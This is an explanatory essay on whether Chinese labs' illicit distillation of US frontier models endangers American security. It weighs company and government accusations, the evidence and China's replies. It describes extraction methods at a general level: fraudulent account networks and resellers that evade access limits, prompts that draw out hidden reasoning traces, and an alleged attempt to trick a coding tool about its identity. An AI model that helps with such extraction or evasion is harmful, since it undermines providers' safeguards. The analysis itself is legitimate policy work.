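# Whether illicit distillation of US frontier models is a national-security threat to the United States

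## What distillation is and when it becomes illicit

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. American AI companies and the US government accuse Chinese labs of distilling the leading American models on a huge scale without permission, and call this a threat to national security. Critics reply that the method is ordinary, that nobody has shown how much the Chinese labs gain from it, and that loosely calling it theft will lead to bad laws.

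The dispute was still growing in late 2026. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six Chinese firms. In November, Reuters published *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), a report on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese entities were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, and noted that distillation is not illegal and is common in other parts of the world.

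### Teacher and student

In distillation, one model, called the teacher, supplies answers, and another, called the student, trains on them. The idea goes back to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, they wanted to combine a large group of models that worked together into one that was cheaper to run. They also saw a weakness in the usual training method, which penalized a model as much for confusing a dog with a fox as for confusing a dog with a pizza.

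Distillation can train a student model on a teacher model's probabilities as well as the right answers. Shown a picture, the teacher might give a 30% chance that it contains a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. A student trained on those figures learns that dogs look much more like cats than like cars, which the label "dog" alone would not teach it.

This classic form needs access to the teacher's inner workings, so an outsider can't apply it to a closed commercial model. People now also use the word more loosely, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, separates the technical sense from the everyday one in his course on training methods (Lambert, in *Lecture 7*). When people say that Chinese labs distil GPT or Claude, they mean that a lab sends the teacher many questions and trains its own model on the text of the answers, without matching the teacher's probabilities.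 The teacher is in effect a source of training data, and the dispute is over who may use that data.

### Where another model's answers enter training

A lab builds a language model in stages and can use a teacher model in nearly all of them. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute, published the data and code for every stage.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training its larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which are units of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. This was followed by training on a much smaller amount of selected material, heavy in mathematics and code. After this, the model has learned a great deal but doesn't yet behave like an assistant.

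Post-training turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The Olmo team started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. They then tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 advanced chips, with about 47 days for pre-training and related early stages and about nine for post-training.

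*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives one of the fuller accounts of how a teacher model fits into this sequence. It treats adversarial distillation as a grave threat, but its technical description is useful even to readers who disagree. It lists four ways a lab can use a stronger model.

The most obvious use of the teacher model is to write training data. The lab asks the teacher for problems, scenarios and solutions, then trains the student on them, most naturally as worked examples in supervised fine-tuning. Lambert judges that generated examples have largely replaced human-written ones at this step, because distillation outperforms most human writers at scale.

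A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The student can then learn to imitate the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. *OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) explains that the release of several models with visible traces, including DeepSeek's R1, made it possible to train small models on the reasoning of larger ones. Many US developers now hide their models' traces to prevent such training.

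Sources disagree about how well hiding the reasoning works. CNAS says that carefully built prompts can still extract reasoning from American systems. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a critic of the theft framing, sees no evidence that distillers obtain full hidden traces (Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, describes a technique that falls somewhere between, in which DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used, but a student model can still be trained on it.

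Developers can use a strong model to clean a training set by removing duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors. CNAS counts this as distillation, but that is a broad use of the term because the student model may never train on text the teacher wrote.

The last job is grading, since reinforcement learning needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. CNAS points out that checking "1 + 2 = 3" is easy, but judging whether a model has moved an entire codebase into another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader. Lambert estimates that having a human judge between two answers costs from $1 to more than $10, while having a model do it costs less than a cent. A student trained this way gets the teacher's grades but has to find the solutions itself.

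### The answers, not the model

Distillation is different from stealing a model, though people on both sides of the argument sometimes describe it that way. A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights of today's leading models probably fill a file of several terabytes. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained the difference to senators in April 2026 (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief who copies the file gets the model's full abilities at once and can alter the model at will, without needing a world-class team, months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost.

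A distiller gets no such file, and the model is still, as Sokhansanj puts it, a black box to them. The distilling lab needs its own base model, chips to train it on, and staff who know which questions are worth asking. Toner told the committee that distillation cannot be used to steal a model wholesale but can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work.

Any one distillation campaign causes a smaller loss than theft of the weights would, but it is harder to prevent. American companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and CNAS observes that distillation bypasses those defences entirely. Distillers use the API, the interface through which software sends a model questions and receives answers, just as paying customers do. Toner warns that tighter checks on API access are likely to stop some honest customers too.

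### Ordinary practice

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that the company has to build a frontier model before it can distil a smaller one from it. For several generations, each new Flash model has matched or beaten the previous generation's larger Pro model. OpenAI sells customers a tool for distilling its models into custom versions.

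Researchers outside the big companies also distill models. Quanta Magazine reports that a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, trained the reasoning model Sky-T1 by distillation for less than $450, with results similar to those of a much larger open model. The training data for Olmo 3 includes machine-written examples with long reasoning traces, and CNAS cites that model as an example of legitimate distillation.

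Commercial rivals also distil one another's models, according to Elon Musk. In April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer for OpenAI asked whether his own company, xAI, had distilled its technology. "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," Musk replied, adding that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models (*New York Times*, via TechRound). Musk had an incentive to make the practice sound universal, so his general claim deserves some discount. His admission about xAI is more credible because it did not help him in court. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called distillation a common practice that is becoming less and less accepted.

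American labs also train their models on the outputs of Chinese ones. In July 2026 the US company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a large model pre-trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The company began post-training by fine-tuning Inkling on data generated by open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One was Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot, one of the Chinese firms accused of distilling Claude. Thinking Machines says this step used a small fraction of the compute and that most went to reinforcement learning.

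In *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital points out how odd it is that an American lab may lawfully learn from Kimi but is prohibited from using GPT's or Claude's outputs in the same way. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, some of what American developers learn from Kimi may have originally come from American models.

### When distillation becomes illicit

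Illicit distillation uses the same training method as accepted distillation but differs in how the distiller got access to the teacher model. It relies on access that the provider forbids, for instance through false accounts, a disguised location, or a reseller that hides the customer's identity. Companies and officials also call it a "distillation attack" or "adversarial distillation".

The accusers mostly agree on what makes distillation illicit. In its complaint, Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" but objects to the use of some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. NSA, CISA and FBI likewise accept the technique as legitimate and useful, and object to "unauthorized access" that violates the companies' terms of use. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation also requires that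 the distillation serve a foreign adversary, or an entity under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up that used the same false accounts for itself would therefore fall outside that definition.

A single prompt is rarely enough to identify illicit distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which any office worker might send. The company becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

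Limits on who may use a model, and from where, are often confused with limits on what customers may do with its answers, particularly whether they may train a competing product. Toner explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all found a breach of their terms because the aim was to build direct competitors. A ban on building competitors protects a business, and it would apply equally to a rival in California that had registered its account honestly. The limit on location is more closely tied to security, since Anthropic gives national security as its reason for not selling Claude in China.

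Private companies write most of the rules that make distillation illicit, and they could change them. Sequoia Capital, which stands to gain from cheaper models as an investor, wants US labs to sell training rights to approved Western firms. That would make some forbidden distillation legitimate, though the technique would be the same. Breaching the companies' terms may or may not also break the law, and Sokhansanj doubts that "theft" is the right word for it.

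The US government has so far distinguished between distillation as a technique and how the distiller gets access to a model. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models (quoted in Sokhansanj). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy from Anthropic.

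### What a threat claim has to show

Breaking a company's terms of service is a commercial wrong, and most commercial wrongs do not endanger a country. Illicit distillation threatens US national security only if Chinese labs did it at scale, it made their models better than they would otherwise have been, and the improvement harms the United States.

Scale is the easiest to investigate because it leaves traces in account records and traffic logs, but the accusing companies hold most of these records.

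The improvement is much harder to establish, and large volumes don't prove it. A lab could collect millions of answers from Claude and learn little that it couldn't have learned from its own models, open models or paid experts. The gain that matters is the one the lab wouldn't have achieved without distillation. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, treats the size of that gain as the core question. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese firms' model development. Toner thinks its importance is unclear from public information, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

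Isolating the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS concedes that outside analysts have none of what they would need to do this. It instead infers a benefit from the firms' behaviour, arguing that capable companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble without benefiting. This is a reasonable argument that they gain something, but it doesn't establish whether they gain weeks or years.

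Distillation could harm US security in two ways. First, the capabilities gained might be used in ways that damage it, such as for military planning, surveillance or cyberattacks. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* ranks military and public-security use as the most important objection to distillation, ahead of the breach of terms and the shortcut to the frontier. Second, distillation might shrink an American lead that matters to security, even if China's military never uses a distilled model. Anyone making this second argument has to explain how the lead helps US security and how much of it distillation removes.

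The harm must also result from the capability the model gained through distillation. Suppose a Chinese military unit sorts documents with a model whose maker once distilled Claude to improve the model's coding. If the model could have sorted those documents just as well without the distillation, the unit's use of it is no evidence that distillation made the United States less safe.

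## What American companies and agencies say Chinese labs did

The public accusations began with DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model caused American technology shares to fall sharply in January 2025. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million, which is very little for a model of that quality. Within days of the market fall, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but declined to give details.

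On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had got around its geographic restrictions with third-party routers and masking techniques. Just Security, an online journal of national-security law, adds that the employees were systematically harvesting the models' outputs. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Congress that most of the hostile activity it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

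The memo ties the activity to DeepSeek's own employees, which is a much stronger claim than the suspicion of January 2025. Public reports on the memo describe methods but don't give the number of accounts or exchanges, so a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek took a few thousand answers or many millions.

In the same month, Google reported a campaign in which somebody sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning traces. Lawfare, a national-security law site, lists Google with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that said they had been victims, but Google did not say who was responsible.

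CNAS acknowledges in its introduction that Google identified no particular actors, but several pages later it writes that the reports from all three companies attribute campaigns to particular Chinese entities "with high confidence". Google's report shows that someone tried to distil Gemini, but it isn't evidence against any Chinese lab.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published the most detailed company account on February 23, 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three labs. The labs had different aims, but more than one sought "agentic" skills, the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.

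| Lab | Exchanges | Skills the lab sought | How Anthropic identified the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised accounts, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
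| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, although DeepSeek is the name most people know.

Anthropic says that in some requests DeepSeek asked Claude for safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Few customers outside China would have a use for this material, which makes the attribution to DeepSeek somewhat easier to believe.

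The MiniMax case has better evidence of purpose, because Anthropic caught the campaign while it was running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed proves little by itself, since many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day. The match between the traffic and a later product launch is stronger evidence.

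Anthropic's report mostly gives conclusions, though the company says it published it "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It released no logs or account records, gave no start and end dates for the three campaigns, and showed one sample prompt, which only approximates the real ones. It says industry partners saw the same actors on their platforms "in some cases" but doesn't say which. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold some of this, since details of its detection methods would help other distillers avoid them. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same report to argue for chip controls.

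The 16 million figure is also uncertain. The labs bought access through commercial resellers that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic, so the figure may include some ordinary use. It may also leave out a lot of distillation that Anthropic never detected.

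In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. It made the accusation in a letter, seen by Reuters, to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). If the figures are right, this campaign of about six weeks was far bigger than the three earlier ones combined.

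Those figures work out to roughly 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer could easily reach 26 a day, so an outsider who saw only a few accounts would probably notice nothing wrong.

The claim of large-scale unauthorised access is nevertheless well supported. Anthropic relied on several kinds of trace that are hard to fake together, and OpenAI separately linked DeepSeek's staff to similar conduct. Anthropic also admitted that tens of thousands of false accounts had got past its checks, an embarrassing failure that a company is unlikely to invent. No court has tested the attributions, though. A lawsuit might have made the logs public, but a Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

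### The White House memorandum

The US government adopted the accusation on April 23, 2026, when Michael Kratsios issued White House memorandum NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information indicating that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models.

Kratsios did not say what the information was or name any company. A State Department cable asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Anthropic had accused the same three labs two months earlier, so the cable may rest entirely on Anthropic's evidence.

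Kratsios also conceded in the memorandum that foreign actors could not replicate the full capabilities of the American models, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But they could release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Many later accusers leave out this concession, which deserves weight because Kratsios had every reason to make the threat sound as large as possible. He gave no estimate of how far short the copies fall.

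Some news reports overstated the charge. The Washington Examiner said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract the models themselves, whereas Kratsios had described people using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to collect a model's answers.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the government promised in the memorandum to share information about these campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate. In July Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model.

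### What the September advisory adds

In an advisory published on September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI extended the accusation to six Chinese firms and to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the detail on each company "unusually specific".

According to the agencies, Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen at software engineering, customer-service dialogue and creating images and characters. They say MiniMax took reasoning and coding data for its M2 model, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. They also say StepFun sought coding and agentic skills for its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026, and Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude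 Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) links Z.AI's distillation to step-by-step reasoning.

MiniMax's use of Claude Code is a reason for caution about volume figures, which may include use other than distillation. A Chinese company that pays for Claude through a reseller to write its own software breaks Anthropic's access rules, but it isn't necessarily training a model on the answers.

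Some of the advisory repeats what Anthropic had already published. SecureWorld describes a passage about MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported in February. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* lists the skills Moonshot wanted, and the list closely matches Anthropic's. On those points the agencies are probably passing on Anthropic's findings rather than confirming them independently.

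Other parts seem to be new. Anthropic's February report did not mention StepFun or Z.AI, and Anthropic would not normally see what a Chinese lab asks GPT, Gemini or Grok. The agencies also say the firms test the answers they receive for signs of tampering. That would be hard to learn from one American company's account records, so the agencies may have had other sources, though they don't identify any.

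NSA, CISA and FBI give less precise figures than Anthropic. They say the six firms together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", but they don't break this down by firm. Anthropic's two reports alone add up to about 45 million exchanges.

### Where the advisory's lists go wrong

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Four of the twelve were not released until after June 2025: Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

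DeepSeek released the original versions of V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025. The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, did not come out until February 2025, so none of the listed Claude models could have helped train the R1 that alarmed investors.

The list makes sense if the agencies meant the whole V3 family and put the end of the campaign too early. DeepSeek kept updating both V3 and R1, releasing a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have been used to train V3.2. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time for the original models.

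The MiniMax entry has the same problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro as a source for M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Later versions of M2 could again explain this. The DeepSeek list also includes "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold. The agencies probably meant GPT-4.1 nano.

The agencies' list for Moonshot has a different problem, because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Using it requires no false account or disguised location, so Moonshot's use of it would not be illicit distillation even in the agencies' own sense. The list also includes GPT-3, a model from 2020, and it is hard to see what a leading lab would have wanted from it in 2025. The agencies seem to have listed every American model they could connect with Moonshot, whether or not its use broke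 a rule.

This suggests that the agencies assembled the lists from several sources without checking them closely, so each claim that a particular American model was used to train a particular Chinese one needs separate support. It isn't evidence that the campaigns didn't happen.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covers the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. People who quoted it as the full cost of building V3 were therefore wrong, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything. The agencies don't estimate what the distilled data was worth. SecureWorld describes their use of the figure as advocacy because they offer no independent accounting of the costs.

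### Evidence from Chinese documents

Almost everything above comes from American companies or the US government. For a November 2026 review, Reuters looked at what Chinese institutions themselves had written. The review appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described a more systematic method, in which they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery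 company, reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, so that a smaller model could learn to organise them.

Reuters also found Chinese companies building software to automate the process and specialist workers preparing the training material. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to labs short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and train on it repeatedly. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers were also using American models' outputs.

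The three papers are the firmest evidence that Chinese institutions train models on answers from American models, because the researchers publicly report doing so. But the papers support a less serious accusation than Anthropic's. The Shanghai project used thousands of answers, while Anthropic counted millions, and none of the papers shows anyone using false accounts. Universities outside China do similar work.

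Alibaba's paper matters more than the two from Shanghai Jiao Tong, because Alibaba is one of the six firms named in the advisory and sells models that compete with OpenAI's. Its researchers openly did something close to what OpenAI's terms forbid, a year before the campaign that Anthropic described to the Senate. That makes Anthropic's accusation more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the numbers.

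### How China has answered

The accused companies have mostly said nothing. None of the three labs in Anthropic's February report had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about the June letter, and did not answer its questions about the November review. No accused firm has publicly offered another explanation for the traffic that Anthropic traced to its staff. Their silence isn't an admission, and lawyers would probably advise it when sanctions are possible.

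The Chinese government has been more vocal. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In May, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026). After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength and told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*.

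China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In a separate statement about the threat of sanctions, the ministry said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

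The charge of double standards has some merit because Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, but that model is open-weight, unlike Claude. The quoted replies defend distillation as a technique, which the American agencies don't dispute, and don't address the false accounts.

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual-property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting in cases of theft. It made no concrete commitments.

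### State awareness and the "core" of China's strategy

Two of the agencies' larger claims have much weaker support than the claim of unauthorised access. One is that the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. It knew of the accusations by July 2026, because American officials had raised them with its regulators in person, and Anthropic's report had been public since February. But the agencies publish nothing that would settle whether it knew about the campaigns in late 2024, when the agencies say they began.

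SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was aware of the distillation but present no direct evidence that it directed it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies' position is that Beijing tacitly encouraged the distillation without ordering it. The Chinese documents fit that description fairly well. Reuters found that the government encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for China's factories, but that its documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

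CNAS observes that three labs with different aims used similar methods, and suggests that their efforts were "possibly coordinated". A simpler explanation is that the labs bought access from the same reseller, or the same kind of reseller, which would leave similar traces even if they never communicated. Anthropic says that labs obtained access through commercial resellers that run these account networks.

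The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six firms build models is also weak. They infer it from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, but they don't compare distillation with everything else that went into the models, including the firms' own research, chips and data. They say that distillation gives the firms "significantly shorter" development times but don't estimate how much shorter.

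People close to the matter also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some Chinese researchers sound closer to the American view. Wang Xiang of Fudan University, quoted by CNAS, said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", although he did not say how much they rely on them.

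At one point the agencies also write as if the whole "China-based AI sector" had adopted this strategy. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not among the six firms. It banned the distillation of rival models in 2023, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, and its Doubao chatbot had 345 million monthly users by March 2026, more than Qwen and DeepSeek combined. The ban doesn't prove that nobody at ByteDance distils, and Doubao's popularity doesn't show that its models are technically strong. The Next Web suggests that ByteDance's models do worse on benchmarks than its user numbers would imply, so a supporter of the agencies' view could cite ByteDance as a sign that labs end up with weaker models when they don't distil.

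## The case that illicit distillation threatens national security

People who call illicit distillation a security threat disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on it. Mahmood (2026) writes in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Chinese developers cannot train state-of-the-art models on their own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, published the paper. Fedasiuk (2026) takes a milder view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He objects to the industrial-scale fraud, not to distillation itself, and thinks stopping it would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

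Washington has largely accepted that there is a threat. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would list and sanction companies responsible for illicit distillation, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump assumed the danger without arguing for it, and gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies to protect the companies' technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks".

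The argument itself comes from AI companies and think tanks. Put together, its strongest version runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will add so much to military, intelligence and cyber power that the United States is safer with a clear lead over China.
2. Chinese labs have the talent, energy and data to compete but too few advanced chips, so without outside help they would fall further behind.
3. Illicit distillation gives them abilities sooner and more cheaply than they could develop them alone.
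4. Some of those abilities reach people who would use them against the United States, such as China's army, or criminals who download an open-weight model.
5. American companies cannot stop the distillation by themselves.
6. Illicit distillation therefore threatens US national security, and the government should act against it.

The case depends mostly on the claim that distillation gives Chinese labs something they couldn't soon get another way. In support, OpenAI's memo to Congress, which Mahmood quotes, describes "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that combine generated data, data cleaning and training on preferred answers. That description shows effort and skill, but not how much the resulting models improved. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, concede that the size of the gain is "unclear and disputed", partly because another model's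 answers can interact unpredictably with the training a model has already had.

### A shortcut past the chip controls

US chip controls restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Distillation could weaken these controls because a lab that lacks the chips to develop an ability can instead collect answers from an American model that already has it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes this as undercutting the controls "at the software layer".

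Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from at least several months now, by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping distillation. It doesn't say how many of those months depend on stopping distillation. Most of them could come from stopping chip smuggling and the rental of data centres outside China.

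Distillation weakens export controls on chips only if it replaces work that needs scarce chips, rather than work that a good engineering team could do anyway. Anthropic says that distilling at scale takes a minimum amount of compute, so the controls also limit distillation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours sanctions, therefore claims in *AI Distillation Attacks* only that distillation partly circumvents the controls.

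Mahmood infers that distillation has a large effect because China's lag has been steady. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a few months. He thinks this fits a cycle in which a Chinese lab distils each new American model and then releases its own. But Chinese labs would also trail by a fairly steady interval if they waited to see which American ideas worked and then rebuilt them.

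CNAS also argues that distillation frees up computing power for Chinese labs. When a lab asks Claude to write training examples, American data centres do the computing, and the lab can use its own chips for other work. The amount of computing power this frees directly is probably modest. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For a model of a given size, generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one. Generating 400 billion tokens would therefore take about 2% of the computation needed to pre-train a model of the same size on 5.5 trillion tokens, the amount used for Olmo 3. Claude is presumably much larger than Olmo 3, which raises the figure, and Anthropic won't have caught every exchange.

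The Chinese lab saves more by not having to build a model as good as Claude before it can get such answers. But this is the same shortcut to the frontier described earlier, so treating the borrowed computing power as a large extra harm would count much of the gain twice.

Distillation might also shrink the American lead by reducing the revenue of American labs, which pay for research out of subscriptions and API fees. Wildeford and Bearman cite data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. If Chinese competitors can offer similar models almost free, the American companies may struggle to recover such sums. This becomes a security problem only if the lost sales are large enough to slow American research and the Chinese models would have sold worse without distillation.

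Distillation can also harm the United States by leading it to misjudge China. Anthropic said in February that people who don't know about the distillation take Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed. Wildeford and Bearman compare this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles and planned badly as a result. The comparison is fair, but it is in tension with the rest of the case, because a rival that only appears strong is less dangerous than a strong one.

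### Who ends up with the abilities

When a Chinese lab distils Claude, other labs may benefit too. CNAS points out that once one lab has absorbed an ability, others can distil it from that lab's model without false accounts. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a second memo from IAPS, describes the gains as cascading through the Chinese and wider open-source ecosystem. If that is right, Anthropic could lose most of what it is protecting even if only one lab gets through.

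The spread depends on abilities surviving a second round of copying, and on labs continuing to publish their weights. They may not continue, since Anthropic says in *2028* that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves. Published weights also help American developers, as Thinking Machines' use of Kimi shows.

The accusers worry most about use by the Chinese army and security services. Just Security stresses China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which commercial technology passes to the armed forces. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability for targeting or finding software flaws within weeks. CNAS fears that Chinese models with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5 would help groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has already infiltrated American critical infrastructure. Wildeford and Bearman also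 point to Russia, whose military developers adapt Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine.

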